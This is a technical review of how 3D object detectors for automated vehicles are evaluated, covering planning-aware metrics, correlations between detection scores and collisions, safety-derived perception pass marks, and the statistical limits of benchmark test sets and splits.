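A car usually stops early when it perceives an object as closer than it is, but it can stop too late when it perceives the object as farther away. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) build this difference into planning-aware average precision. They remove objects that are hidden from the car, then match boxes to the remaining objects by the average displacement of the four corners, with limits of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m. Finally, they reject any match in which the box's nearest surface is more than 0.5 m farther away than the object's. This last limit represents the safety margin that a planner keeps around objects.

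In their illustration, a box 0.25 m too far away scores 1.0. A box 0.75 m too far away scores 0 because it exceeds the margin, while a box 0.75 m too close scores 0.75 because it fails only the strictest of the four limits.

The team tested the metric with nuPlan, a benchmark that scores a planner's driving in simulations based on recorded traffic. They shifted the true objects by 0.6 m, gave them to a planner, and recorded how well it drove. In the table, P-mAP is the mean of the planning-aware score over classes.

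| Shift | mAP | P-mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.928 |
| Objects within 20 m, closer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| Objects within 20 m, farther | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, closer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| Objects beyond 20 m, farther | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

mAP was practically the same whether nearby objects seemed too close or too far away, but the driving score differed clearly. An error in heading produced an even larger gap. When the team turned every object by 45 degrees, mAP stayed at 100 because it used only box centres, but the driving score dropped to 0.654.

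In the last row of the table, however, shifting distant objects farther away reduced P-mAP to 25.0, about as low as shifting nearby objects did, yet the planner drove almost as well as with perfect perception. Tanaka and colleagues write that P-mAP represents this behaviour well, but from their results it seems to greatly overstate the effect of errors beyond 20 m. Removing hidden objects is also a risky simplification, because a pedestrian behind a parked van may step into the road.

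On real nuScenes detections, the new metric, P-mAP, ranked well-known detectors differently from mAP. BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, had the highest mAP, 68.4, but a P-mAP of only 26.0. CenterPoint had the highest P-mAP, 36.9, with an mAP of 56.3. The driving tests used artificial errors, however, so they do not show that a car with CenterPoint would collide less often than one with BEVFusion.

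A related metric starts from a written requirement. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, require that a box cover the whole object as seen from the car, and that it lie no farther away than the object. In their later work on uncompromising spatial constraints (USC), they score how nearly a box meets both conditions:

USC = coverage × distance ratio.

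Coverage is the share of the object's area in the camera's view that the box covers. For the distance ratio, they take the object's closest point and the two outermost corners visible from the car. They divide each point's true distance by its reported distance, cap the result at 1, and take the geometric mean of the three. (The formula in the 2026 paper has "max" where the accompanying text calls for "min".)

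Suppose a box covers 90% of a truck's visible area. If it places all three points at 10.5 m when they are really at 10 m, the USC is 0.90 × 0.952 ≈ 0.86. With the same coverage and the points at 9.5 m, the USC is 0.90, since being too close costs nothing. This leaves a loophole, which the 2022 paper acknowledges. A detector that placed every box right in front of the bumper would meet the requirement perfectly, and the car would never move. The final metric therefore averages USC with the ordinary nuScenes score:

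NDS-USC = ½ × (NDS + mean USC over objects and classes).

Liao and colleagues also used the idea to train SparseDrive, a model that learns perception and planning together, by giving more weight to errors on the near side of an object. Over ten training runs, the average share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, a reduction of about 30%. NDS also fell slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so anyone choosing between the two versions by NDS would have picked the one with more collisions. The team measured these collisions by comparing planned paths with nuScenes recordings, in which the other road users cannot react.

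### Detection scores and collisions in simulation

All these metrics rest on the idea that average accuracy is a poor guide to driving. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested that idea directly in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, and their results are the best evidence against it. They trained eight kinds of lidar detector and saved a version of each after 36 hours and another after 72. They then connected each of the 16 detectors to the same planner, PlanT, and had the car drive 36 routes of about 1.5 km each through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator, changing only the detector. They compared each detector's accuracy on those drives with its number of collisions.

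Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their earlier simulations. The table gives the absolute values of both teams' correlations. A value of 1 means a perfect linear relationship between the score and collisions, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Score | Correlation with collisions, Schreier and colleagues | Correlation with collision rate, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AP or mAP | 0.903 | 0.699 |
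| NDS | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| mAP weighted by closeness | 0.955 | not tested |
| AP weighted by heading | 0.894 | not tested |
| Average change in the planner's path | 0.770 | not tested |
| USC alone | not tested | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | not tested | 0.925 |

Ordinary AP was a very good predictor in the first experiment. Of the 16 detectors, those that missed fewer objects overall mostly seem to have missed fewer in the car's path too, although a detector can have high recall and still miss the people most at risk, like detector B on the crossing. Giving more weight to nearby objects improved the prediction further, which fits the reasoning behind the distance-weighted SDE score. However, it worsened the prediction of CARLA's overall driving score, because that score also depends on how much of the route a car completes, and cautious cars complete less.

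The metric based on the planner's path did worst, even though it used the same planner that drove the car. It measures how far the planned positions move when the planner gets the detector's objects instead of the true ones, so it is related to PKL but not identical. It may have done poorly because it averages over every frame, and danger may last for only a few. Schreier and colleagues advise against judging detectors by planner-based metrics alone.

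The small differences in the table deserve little weight. With 16 independent detectors, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.903, and two versions of the same detector are not fully independent. The gap between 0.903 and 0.907 is therefore too small to support any conclusion. Liao and colleagues' summary of their earlier study does not give the number of detectors, so it is hard to judge how reliable the advantage of 0.925 over 0.806 is. USC alone was barely better than NDS, and only the combination of the two was clearly better.

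Schreier and colleagues acknowledge that their study used a single planner and that the driving score is a fairly simple measure. A planner that reacted differently to ghosts or wrong headings could change the correlations. The car also received its lane and the state of traffic lights from the simulator, so it could not misread either. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a combined safety score for object and lane detection and treats errors in the two as connected.

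Another limit, which matters more for benchmarks, is that the team calculated the detection scores from the same drives in which they counted the collisions. Benchmark scores come from data recorded on other streets, usually with another car, so they could predict a vehicle's collisions less well.

### Later tests of whole driving systems

The closest later studies compare complete driving systems instead of swapping only the detector, so they do not repeat Schreier and colleagues' experiment. They still give reasons not to rely on one high correlation.

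*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving methods' scores on recorded data with their driving in a simulator. An overall score that includes safety and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with driving quality, but its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45. The paper attributes the lower correlation to a ceiling effect, in which nearly every method scores close to the maximum and the score barely distinguishes them. Detector scores could have the same problem when all the detectors find nearly every pedestrian in an easy test set.

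*iPad* (2025) studied one planner at different stages of training and found that collision-related scores on recorded data correlated negatively with driving performance in simulation. The paper suggests that this happened because recorded road users do not react to the car. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covered more simulated towns and measures of driving than earlier studies, and found that errors on recorded data predicted driving performance even less well than those studies had suggested.

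Better detection may also fail to prevent many collisions. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined collisions in the trajectories that four driving systems planned on nuScenes. The systems had detected the object they would have hit in about 71% to 85% of cases, depending on the system. They may still have estimated the object's position or speed incorrectly, but recall could not have revealed such an error.

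### Choosing a detector and accepting one

A high correlation between AP and collisions helps an engineer choose between two detectors. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate a detector's accuracy scores and three days to test it in the simulator. If AP predicts collisions as well as it did for them, a team can discard weak candidates early and simulate only the rest.

The correlation does not show that the chosen detector is good enough, because, like a rank, it would have stayed the same if every detector had caused ten times as many collisions. Even the collision counts would be weak evidence for accepting a car, because one pass over the 36 routes covers only about 54 km.

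Liao and colleagues' estimate for a city intersection shows what can go wrong when a correlation has to supply a collision rate. They assume that automated cars have already reduced collisions there to 5.48 a year, and ask how many more would disappear if the cars also received data from roadside sensors. In their tests, such data raised a safety-oriented version of mAP by 7.5 points. They multiply a correlation of 0.8 by the ratio of two standard deviations, √5.48 ≈ 2.34 for collisions and 5 points for the score, and then by the gain:

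0.8 × (2.34 / 5) × 7.5 ≈ 2.8 fewer collisions a year.

But 2.34 describes how much the yearly count varies by chance, not how much collisions differ between good and bad detectors. If we count collisions over ten years instead, the expected number is 54.8 and the standard deviation is 7.4, so the same formula gives 8.9 fewer collisions, or 0.9 a year. The predicted yearly benefit shrinks by two thirds, although only the counting period has changed. Liao and colleagues say their estimate rests on strong assumptions and call for simulations and field studies to check it.

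Ranking detectors by a safety-oriented metric doesn't test whether they are safe either, because scoring better than the others is still a relative criterion. If nuScenes ranked its entries by PKL, the winner would be the detector that disturbed one planner's predictions the least, and it could still lead that planner to drive into people. CenterPoint's P-mAP of 36.9 was the highest in its comparison, but that score doesn't show whether CenterPoint is fit to drive with.

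The 2022 spatial requirement comes closer to an absolute standard, because a full score means that every box covers its object and lies no farther away than the object. However, Liao and colleagues assume in defining it that the detector reports as many boxes as there are objects, so the requirement does not cover a pedestrian without a box. Some limits inside the other metrics also have a physical basis. Tanaka and colleagues' 0.5 m corresponds to the margin that a planner keeps, and engineers can compare a required deceleration of 8.9 m/s² with what a car's brakes can deliver. Engineers can use such limits to determine whether a single error is dangerous. A pass mark also needs a limit on how often dangerous errors may occur, which depends on how much harm the vehicle may cause.

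## Deriving a perception pass mark from a vehicle-level safety target

To set a safety-derived threshold, engineers start from the harm a vehicle is allowed to cause and work back to the errors its perception is allowed to make. Safety cases have often skipped this step. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier template whose two sample claims are that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template has no argument connecting the two numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether 87% is far too low or more than enough.

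### Missed vehicles on the motorway

The simplest way to connect them is to multiply how often perception fails by how likely the car is to be in a situation where that failure is dangerous. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, worked this out for motorways. The team, from Intel and Mobileye, counts a perception error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision about whether the situation is safe. They assume that the planner follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that includes the distance a car must keep from the vehicle ahead. Perception then makes a safety-relevant error about that vehicle if

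perceived distance > required distance > true distance.

Suppose RSS requires a distance of 60 m and the vehicle ahead is 50 m away. If perception reports 65 m, the planner does not brake although it should, but if perception reports 55 m, the planner still brakes, so the error doesn't count. The perceived distance is infinite for a vehicle that the detector misses completely. Oboril and colleagues call an error severe if it can cause a collision with serious or fatal injuries, which they expect when the two vehicles' speeds differ by more than 30 km/h.

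Even a severe miss does no harm if the vehicle ahead is pulling away. The model is therefore

collision rate = rate of severe misses × probability of a situation in which a miss is dangerous.

The full version adds a similar product for errors that make a situation look more dangerous than it is, such as ghosts. The team left these errors out for motorways because a ghost would have serious consequences only if it caused hard braking for more than a second. At 130 km/h, a one-second ghost leads to a severe collision only if the car behind is less than 20 m away.

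To estimate the probability of a dangerous situation, they used HighD, 150 hours of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. They counted a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking, or if the car behind was closing in and could reach it in less than five seconds.

| Speed (km/h) | Share of driving time | Probability that a miss is dangerous | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 0.234 | 0.308 | 0.072 |
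| 100–130 | 0.640 | 0.176 | 0.113 |
| 130–180 | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| All | 1.000 | | 0.199 |

About one severe miss in five therefore coincides with a dangerous situation. (The text of the paper once gives the total as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range, but the results use 0.199.)

The tolerable collision rate comes from human drivers. In 2019, there were 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries on German motorways, over 252.8 billion km of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one in about 130,000 hours. With a rounded target of one severe collision in 100,000 hours, the model allows

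(1 / 100,000) / 0.199 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵ severe misses per hour,

or one in 20,000 hours. If the automated car has to be ten times safer than that, the limit drops to one severe miss in 200,000 hours.

### An academic detector against the motorway limit

Oboril and colleagues then ran the calculation in the other direction, from a detector's errors to the collisions they would cause. They tested PointPillars on 1.4 hours of lidar recordings published by Lyft. The detector had a recall of around 90%, but nearly all of its misses were harmless. Only three were severe, and together they lasted 17 of the 25,200 frames.

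Seventeen missed frames in 5,040 seconds is 12.1 per hour, although the paper prints "errors/second". The expected collision rate is

12.1 × 0.199 ≈ 2.4 per hour,

or one severe collision every 0.4 hours. The detector's rate of severe misses is about 240,000 times the limit.

The Lyft data lacked detailed speeds for other vehicles, so the team made the pessimistic assumptions that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit. They also had to combine missed detections from Lyft's recordings with situations from German motorways, because no public perception dataset for motorways was large enough. Production systems combine several cameras, lidars and radars, and the team expects them to perform far better than one academic lidar detector.

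The result also depends on how we count a miss that lasts several frames. The calculation treats every frame as a new situation. If we count the three miss events instead of the 17 frames, the rate is 2.1 per hour, and the time between severe collisions rises to about 2.3 hours. Neither count measures the danger well. Oboril and colleagues point out that a single miss lasting 500 out of 1,000 frames produces the same error rate as 100 misses of five frames each, although the single long miss is more dangerous.

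Multiplying the two numbers also relies on the doubtful assumption that misses and dangerous situations are independent. A detector can only miss a vehicle if there is one ahead. Both the rate of severe misses and the figure of 0.199 already include the chance of that, so the model counts it twice and underestimates collisions. Even if every severe miss caused a collision, though, the limit on severe misses would fall only from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. An earlier study that the paper cites found that a miss would be dangerous in about 45% of motorway driving, which would put the limit at 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The detector's rate of severe misses is far above all three limits.

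### Fourteen missed frames

Salay and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and the car-parts supplier DENSO, take the length of a miss into account. They built an argument template around what they call hazardous misperception patterns. Each pattern combines a driving situation in which the wrong behaviour would cause a crash with the sequences of perception errors that would lead to that behaviour. The argument has four steps:

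1. Set an upper bound on the probability of a crash caused by perception. Divide it among the known patterns, and reserve some for crashes that no pattern covers.
2. For each pattern, set bounds on how often the situation occurs, how often the errors occur in that situation, and how often the two together end in a crash. Show that perception cannot cause a crash in this situation without those errors.
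3. Split the error rate by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded streets.
4. Convert each error rate into a miss rate per frame, which developers can measure on suitable recordings.

As a formula, the argument is

crash bound = remainder + Σ (situation rate × error-sequence rate × crash rate).

For the remainder, the team suggests using a US classification of pre-crash situations. It covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the uncovered share would be 0.6% if automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers do.

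Their worked example has one pattern, in which a car drives towards a stopped car in a small city at up to 40 km/h. The detector is again PointPillars, now running at ten frames per second. Its output goes to a tracker, which remembers objects from frame to frame and loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. From physics and simulation, the team found that a further 0.48 seconds without braking, or five frames, could make a crash unavoidable. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times during an approach of at most 55 frames. If each frame has the same independent probability p of a miss, the chance of this is

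P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. The team measured p on KITTI frames with a car ahead and added a margin for sampling error, at 99% confidence. They defined a scene as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 m.

| Scene | Frames tested | Measured miss rate | Upper bound on miss rate | Chance of at least 14 misses |
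|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The two rows, weighted by how often such scenes occur, give a chance of about 1 in 10,000 per approach. The team assumed one stopped car every 500 m and counted every sequence of 14 misses as a crash. The resulting bound is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

At ten frames per second, that amounts to one crash in about 125 hours. This rate is an upper bound rather than a forecast, and almost 90% of it comes from the crowded scenes. The detector's measured miss rate was lower in those scenes, but the test covered only 67 frames, which leaves so much uncertainty that the bound is much higher. The team could lower the bound considerably by testing more frames from crowded scenes, without improving the detector.

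We can also use the formula to derive a pass mark. A car that meets 80 stopped cars an hour, as in the example, could keep such crashes to at most one in 100,000 hours if its detector missed no more than about 4.6% of frames. The pass mark would then be a recall of a little over 95% for the car ahead, which a benchmark could easily report.

But this pass mark depends on the assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Suppose the detector misses one stopped car in 1,000 throughout the approach. The average miss rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the vehicle using the detector could crash roughly every 12 hours.

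The motorway model allows one severely missed frame in 20,000 hours, whereas the stopped-car model allows almost one missed frame in 20. Much of this difference comes from different assumptions about successive misses, though the roads and speeds also differ. Oboril and colleagues treat every severely missed frame as a separate chance of a collision, while Salay and colleagues assume that the tracker bridges short gaps in detection and that long gaps are rare. To choose between the two limits, a developer would need to know how long a detector's misses last, which average recall does not measure.

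The template suits developers who retrain their detectors often, because they have to measure the per-frame miss rates again but can usually keep the rest of the argument. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the stopped-car example, including the nine and five frames, for a detector that draws boxes in camera images.

### A recall of 90% for an aircraft

Pai derives a recall requirement for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A detector checks 12 successive camera images for the sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six.

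The limit comes from an earlier safety assessment of the system. Pilots also look out for signs, so a missing warning has minor consequences, and aviation rules allow one per 1,000 flight hours. The assessment divides this allowance among the system's parts and reserves 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs that the detector misses. An average flight passes two signs, so the assessment halves this figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

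The system misses a sign if the detector fails in at least seven of the 12 images. With an independent miss probability p for each image, the requirement is

Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ < 2 × 10⁻⁴, for k from 7 to 12.

The sum reaches the limit when p is about 0.124. Pai requires p to be at most 0.1, where the sum is only 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the detector needs a recall of at least 0.9. He calculates that a developer needs at least 26,393 independent images to check the miss rate to within 0.012.

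Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent. He considers the independence assumption acceptable for setting requirements but not for checking that a system meets them, so developers also have to test the limit per taxi operation on realistic image sequences. That test is essential because a detector with a recall of 0.9 meets the requirement per image even if it finds the same nine of ten signs in every image and never finds the tenth. Such a detector misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

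PointPillars also had a recall of about 90% on the Lyft recordings, but it exceeded the motorway limit by a factor of 240,000. The same recall is adequate for the aircraft because the system gets 12 attempts at each sign and the pilots are watching too. If the system replaced the pilots' lookout, a missed sign would have worse consequences, so the permitted probability of missing one would be lower.

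### From acceptance criterion to validation target

ISO 21448 separates the acceptance criterion, which limits harm, from the validation target, the measurable value a test has to reach. Betschinske and colleagues describe how developers can derive the target from the criterion, again for the emergency-braking system that may brake for an object that isn't there. With the invented traffic figures used earlier, the system is allowed to cause at most one rear-end collision per 3 million km.

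For needless braking to cause harm, there has to be a car close behind, its driver has to be unable to avoid the collision, and the collision has to be serious enough to count. Developers can include these conditions as probabilities:

permitted rate of needless braking = permitted rate of harm / (P(exposed) × P(not controllable) × P(severe)).

If the three probabilities are 30%, 20% and 50% (also invented), their product is 0.03. The system is then allowed to brake needlessly once every 90,000 km.

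Developers can then derive a limit on false collision predictions. The software must falsely predict a collision before the system brakes for an object that isn't there, but it may discard many of these predictions. If one false prediction in 50 leads to braking, the limit is one false prediction per 1,800 km. This limit is much closer to what perception does than the original limit on collisions.

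To turn a permitted rate into a validation target, developers can require a test drive in which the event never happens. Its length must be at least

distance = −ln(α) / permitted rate,

where α is the accepted chance that a system with too high a rate passes by luck. For α = 5%, the car has to drive about 270,000 km without braking needlessly. If developers treated every needless braking as a collision, it would have to drive 9 million km.

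The shorter distance is justified only if the probabilities are right. They may depend on one another, since a driver who follows closely is more exposed to sudden braking and has less time to react. They may also change when the software does, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established method for adjusting a probability that developers estimated on an earlier version.

### A miss rate for pedestrians

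*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed the safety of its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They complain that ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a vehicle-level limit into requirements for components but "stays vague" about how. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, takes those component requirements as its starting point, but in their view existing standards do not give them to developers of systems like BMW's.

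The team is promoting its own framework, so it has an interest in finding gaps in the standards. But Pai similarly complains that aviation guidance does not explain how to derive a valid requirement for a detector from a limit on failures.

Werling and colleagues use separate formulas for brief and lasting situations. For a brief one, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, the formula is

injury rate = situations per hour × P(system fails) × P(collision) × P(injury).

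For a lasting situation, such as following a truck, they multiply the share of driving time spent in that situation by the number of failures per hour in it. The motorway model has this second form.

The first formula can give a limit for the pedestrian example. To illustrate their method, Werling and colleagues assume that people cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour of driving. Suppose a company halves this figure as a safety margin and allots a fifth of the result to pedestrians who step into the road, which leaves 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Suppose also that the car meets such a pedestrian once in 100 hours, that it hits her in half the cases in which the system fails to react, and that 30% of those collisions cause a severe injury. The permitted probability of failure is then

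1.5 × 10⁻⁸ / (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.3) = 1 × 10⁻⁵.

The safety target allows the system to fail to react to at most one pedestrian in 100,000. If none of that allowance is reserved for planner or brake failures, perception can miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000 for long enough to prevent a timely reaction.

No single sensor has to be that reliable. Werling and colleagues give an example of a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes when at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In a test with 1,000 pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. With an allowance for the limited data, the team estimates their miss probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

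p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

which is just above the limit in the pedestrian example. Testing the combined system as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the team needs only a hundredth of the data.

Most of that saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If fog or a parked van makes two sensors miss the same pedestrian in one encounter out of 10,000, the probability of failure rises tenfold, to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. A test with 1,000 pedestrians would probably include no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, because the sensors use different technologies, and their framework analyses dependent failures separately. Betschinske and colleagues report that other researchers have modelled sensor errors with a formula that allows for dependence.

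A pass mark needs to limit both missed pedestrians and false detections, since a detector could avoid every miss by reporting a pedestrian in every frame, or avoid every false detection by reporting nothing. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* sets a target for the wrong detections that a lidar system accepts, and it recommends a second target for the share of labelled cars that reach the planner. Engineers can derive both targets from the same limit on harm, but they have to decide how much of that limit to allocate to each type of error.

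### A pass mark for one planner

All of these pass marks depend on the rest of the vehicle. In the stopped-car example, the tracker keeps an object for nine missed frames. If it kept the object for only five, 10 misses would be enough to cause a crash instead of 14. At a miss rate of 6.7%, the chance of a dangerous sequence would rise from about 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 300. A developer who replaces the tracker therefore needs a new pass mark, even if the detector and the road stay the same.

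The probability of a dangerous situation also depends on how the car drives. Oboril and colleagues derived this probability from data on human drivers, and they warn that an automated car may behave very differently. A car that keeps longer gaps would get into fewer dangerous situations, so it could tolerate more misses. The team also does not consider the human data, from HighD, representative of German motorways, because the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each recording they added.

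Planners can also cause collisions when perception is correct. Oboril and colleagues exclude such errors because they expect RSS to prevent them. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models both kinds of failure and finds that the planner's failure rate affects safety most. In one set of simulations, the planner mishandles between one in a million and one in 100,000 hazards that perception has detected correctly and in time. The finding partly reflects the model's assumption that perception rarely fails. But planner failures still count against the allowance, so perception cannot have all of it. If the system may fail to react to one pedestrian in 100,000 and the planner already fails that often, perception would have to miss none.

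### Choosing the target

Oboril and colleagues assign the whole allowance to missed vehicles. Their human figure covers all severe accidents on German motorways, including those in which a driver leaves the road or changes lanes into another car, but their model covers only collisions with a vehicle ahead in the same lane. A car that just met their limit would therefore cause severe collisions of this one kind as often as human drivers have severe accidents of any kind. If missed vehicles ahead were assigned a tenth of the allowance, the limit would be one severe miss in 200,000 hours instead of one in 20,000.

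The target also depends on which accidents count. Werling and colleagues leave out collisions that other road users cause and the automated car cannot prevent. They set separate limits for injuries that are at least light, injuries that are at least serious, and deaths, so that fewer light injuries cannot offset more deaths.

Restricting the ODD can make the target stricter. Werling and colleagues point out that people may have fewer accidents in the remaining conditions, which lowers the rate the automated car has to beat.

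## What a benchmark test set is large and independent enough to show

A developer with a pass mark derived from safety still needs a test long enough to check whether a system meets it. The motorway model of Oboril and colleagues gave a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ severe misses per hour, or one every 20,000 hours. The test splits of the main benchmarks last less than one hour.

### What a perfect score would prove

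*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Waymo dataset, reports a test split of 150 scenes of 20 seconds each. The nuScenes test split is the same size, so each split contains 50 minutes of recording. The nuScenes cars averaged 16 km/h while recording, and at that speed a car covers about 13 km in 50 minutes.

Suppose a detector makes no severe miss in a test of T hours. Its true rate of severe misses, λ, may still be well above zero. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of seeing none is

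P(no failures) = e^(−λT).

The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T.

This is the formula for the length of the emergency-braking test drive, solved for the rate instead of the distance. With T = 0.83 hours, the limit is 3.6 severe misses per hour. A detector with no severe misses on the test split could therefore still have one every 17 minutes on average. Showing a rate below 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁵) = 60,000 hours without a failure, which is almost seven years of driving day and night, or about 72,000 times the length of the test split.

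A single failure makes the required test longer.

| Severe misses in the test | 95% upper limit | Limit after 50 minutes (per hour) | Hours needed to show a rate below 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 / T | 3.6 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 / T | 5.7 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 / T | 7.6 | 126,000 |
| 3 | 7.75 / T | 9.3 | 155,000 |

Short tests can still reject a detector. PointPillars made three severe misses in the 1.4 hours of Lyft recordings, which gives a 95% lower confidence limit of about 0.6 per hour, more than 10,000 times the motorway limit. But the recordings are too short to show that a detector meets the motorway limit. Even a detector with no severe misses would have an upper confidence limit of 3 / 1.4 ≈ 2.1 per hour, the same as the rate observed for PointPillars.

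One could object that benchmark scenes are harder than ordinary driving, so that an hour of them counts for more. Caesar and colleagues did choose their 1,000 scenes by hand for dense traffic, rare objects and dangerous situations. They picked these 5.5 hours from 15 hours of driving. Even if the rest contained no danger at all, each hour of nuScenes would stand for only 2.7 of the original hours. The 15 hours were themselves a selection from a larger collection, so the true factor may be higher, but it would have to be about 72,000 to close the gap. (The comparison is only one of scale, since the limit applies to motorways and the recordings come mostly from city streets.)

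### Neighbouring frames

Benchmarks usually count frames and boxes rather than hours, which makes their test sets look much larger. Waymo's annotators labelled ten frames per second, so the 50 minutes contain 30,000 frames. If each frame were an independent trial, detecting the car ahead in every frame would put the miss rate below 1 in 10,000.

But neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s, the average for moving pedestrians in nuScenes, covers 13 cm between consecutive Waymo frames. Her clothes, the light and the wall behind her stay the same, so detectors tend to miss the same object in several consecutive frames, as with the stopped car and the No Entry sign. Caesar and colleagues labelled only two frames per second, and found in a preliminary analysis that they could reliably interpolate those labels to ten or twenty frames per second.

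Sun and colleagues gave each object an identifier that stays with it from frame to frame, so we can compare the number of boxes with the number of objects.

| | Labelled lidar boxes | Tracked objects | Boxes per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 6.1 million | 60,000 | about 100 |
| Pedestrians | 2.8 million | 23,000 | about 120 |
| Cyclists | 67,000 | 620 | about 110 |

If a detector found the cyclist in all 67,000 boxes, the rule of three would also give an upper limit on its miss rate, which is three divided by the number of trials. With boxes as trials, the limit is 3 / 67,000, or one miss in about 22,000. With cyclists as trials, it is 3 / 620, or one in about 200. The test split is a small part of the dataset and would contain fewer than 100 cyclists if it had a proportional share. A detector that misses 3% of cyclists completely could still get a perfect score on them.

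The hypothetical target for pedestrians who step into the road was one failure in 100,000. Checking it directly would require 300,000 different pedestrians stepping into the road, and the system would have to detect every one in time.

Treating all boxes of one object as a single trial is the cautious extreme. Detectors do lose an object in one frame and find it in the next, so the truth lies in between. A standard formula for the effective number of trials is

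n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of frames, m the number of frames per scene, and ρ the correlation between errors in the same scene. The nuScenes test split has about 6,000 labelled frames, 40 per scene. If ρ is 0, all 6,000 count. At 0.1 they are worth about 1,200 independent frames, at 0.5 about 290, and at 1 only 150, one for each scene.

Separate scenes can overlap too, because the recording cars kept returning to the same streets. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja and colleagues (2023) divided the recording areas into cells 60 m long and found that Argoverse 2 has almost four times as many samples as nuScenes but only 1.7 times as many cells with at least one sample.

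### Streets from the training data

The same repeated visits can put a street into both the training and the test split. Lilja and colleagues studied how this affects online mapping, in which a system draws lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings from current sensor data, without a stored map. If a system has trained on a junction, it can recognise the place from a building or a sign and reproduce the map it learned there.

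The team made new splits in which training and test samples come from different places within the same cities, then trained and tested published systems on both the original and new splits. MapTRv2 was the best camera-based system on nuScenes.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test samples within 5 m of a training sample, original split | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| The same, new split | 1.1% | 0.0% |
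| Average loss of mAP on the new split | over 35 points | over 12 points |
| mAP of MapTRv2, original split | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| mAP of MapTRv2, new split | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| mAP of MapTRv2, trained and tested in different cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Two results support the explanation that the systems had memorised the streets. MapTR, one of the systems, drew a side road that none of its cameras could see. When the team gave MapTRv2 four times as many nuScenes frames to train on, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by at most 0.7 points on the new one.

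The order of the systems stayed largely the same, so a leaderboard-relative criterion would have given much the same result on either split. A fixed threshold of 60 would have passed MapTRv2 on the original nuScenes split and failed it by a wide margin on the new one. Smaller differences between methods did change. For example, one way of converting camera images into a view from above beat another by 48.8 to 47.8 on the original split but lost by 19.0 to 20.6 on the new one.

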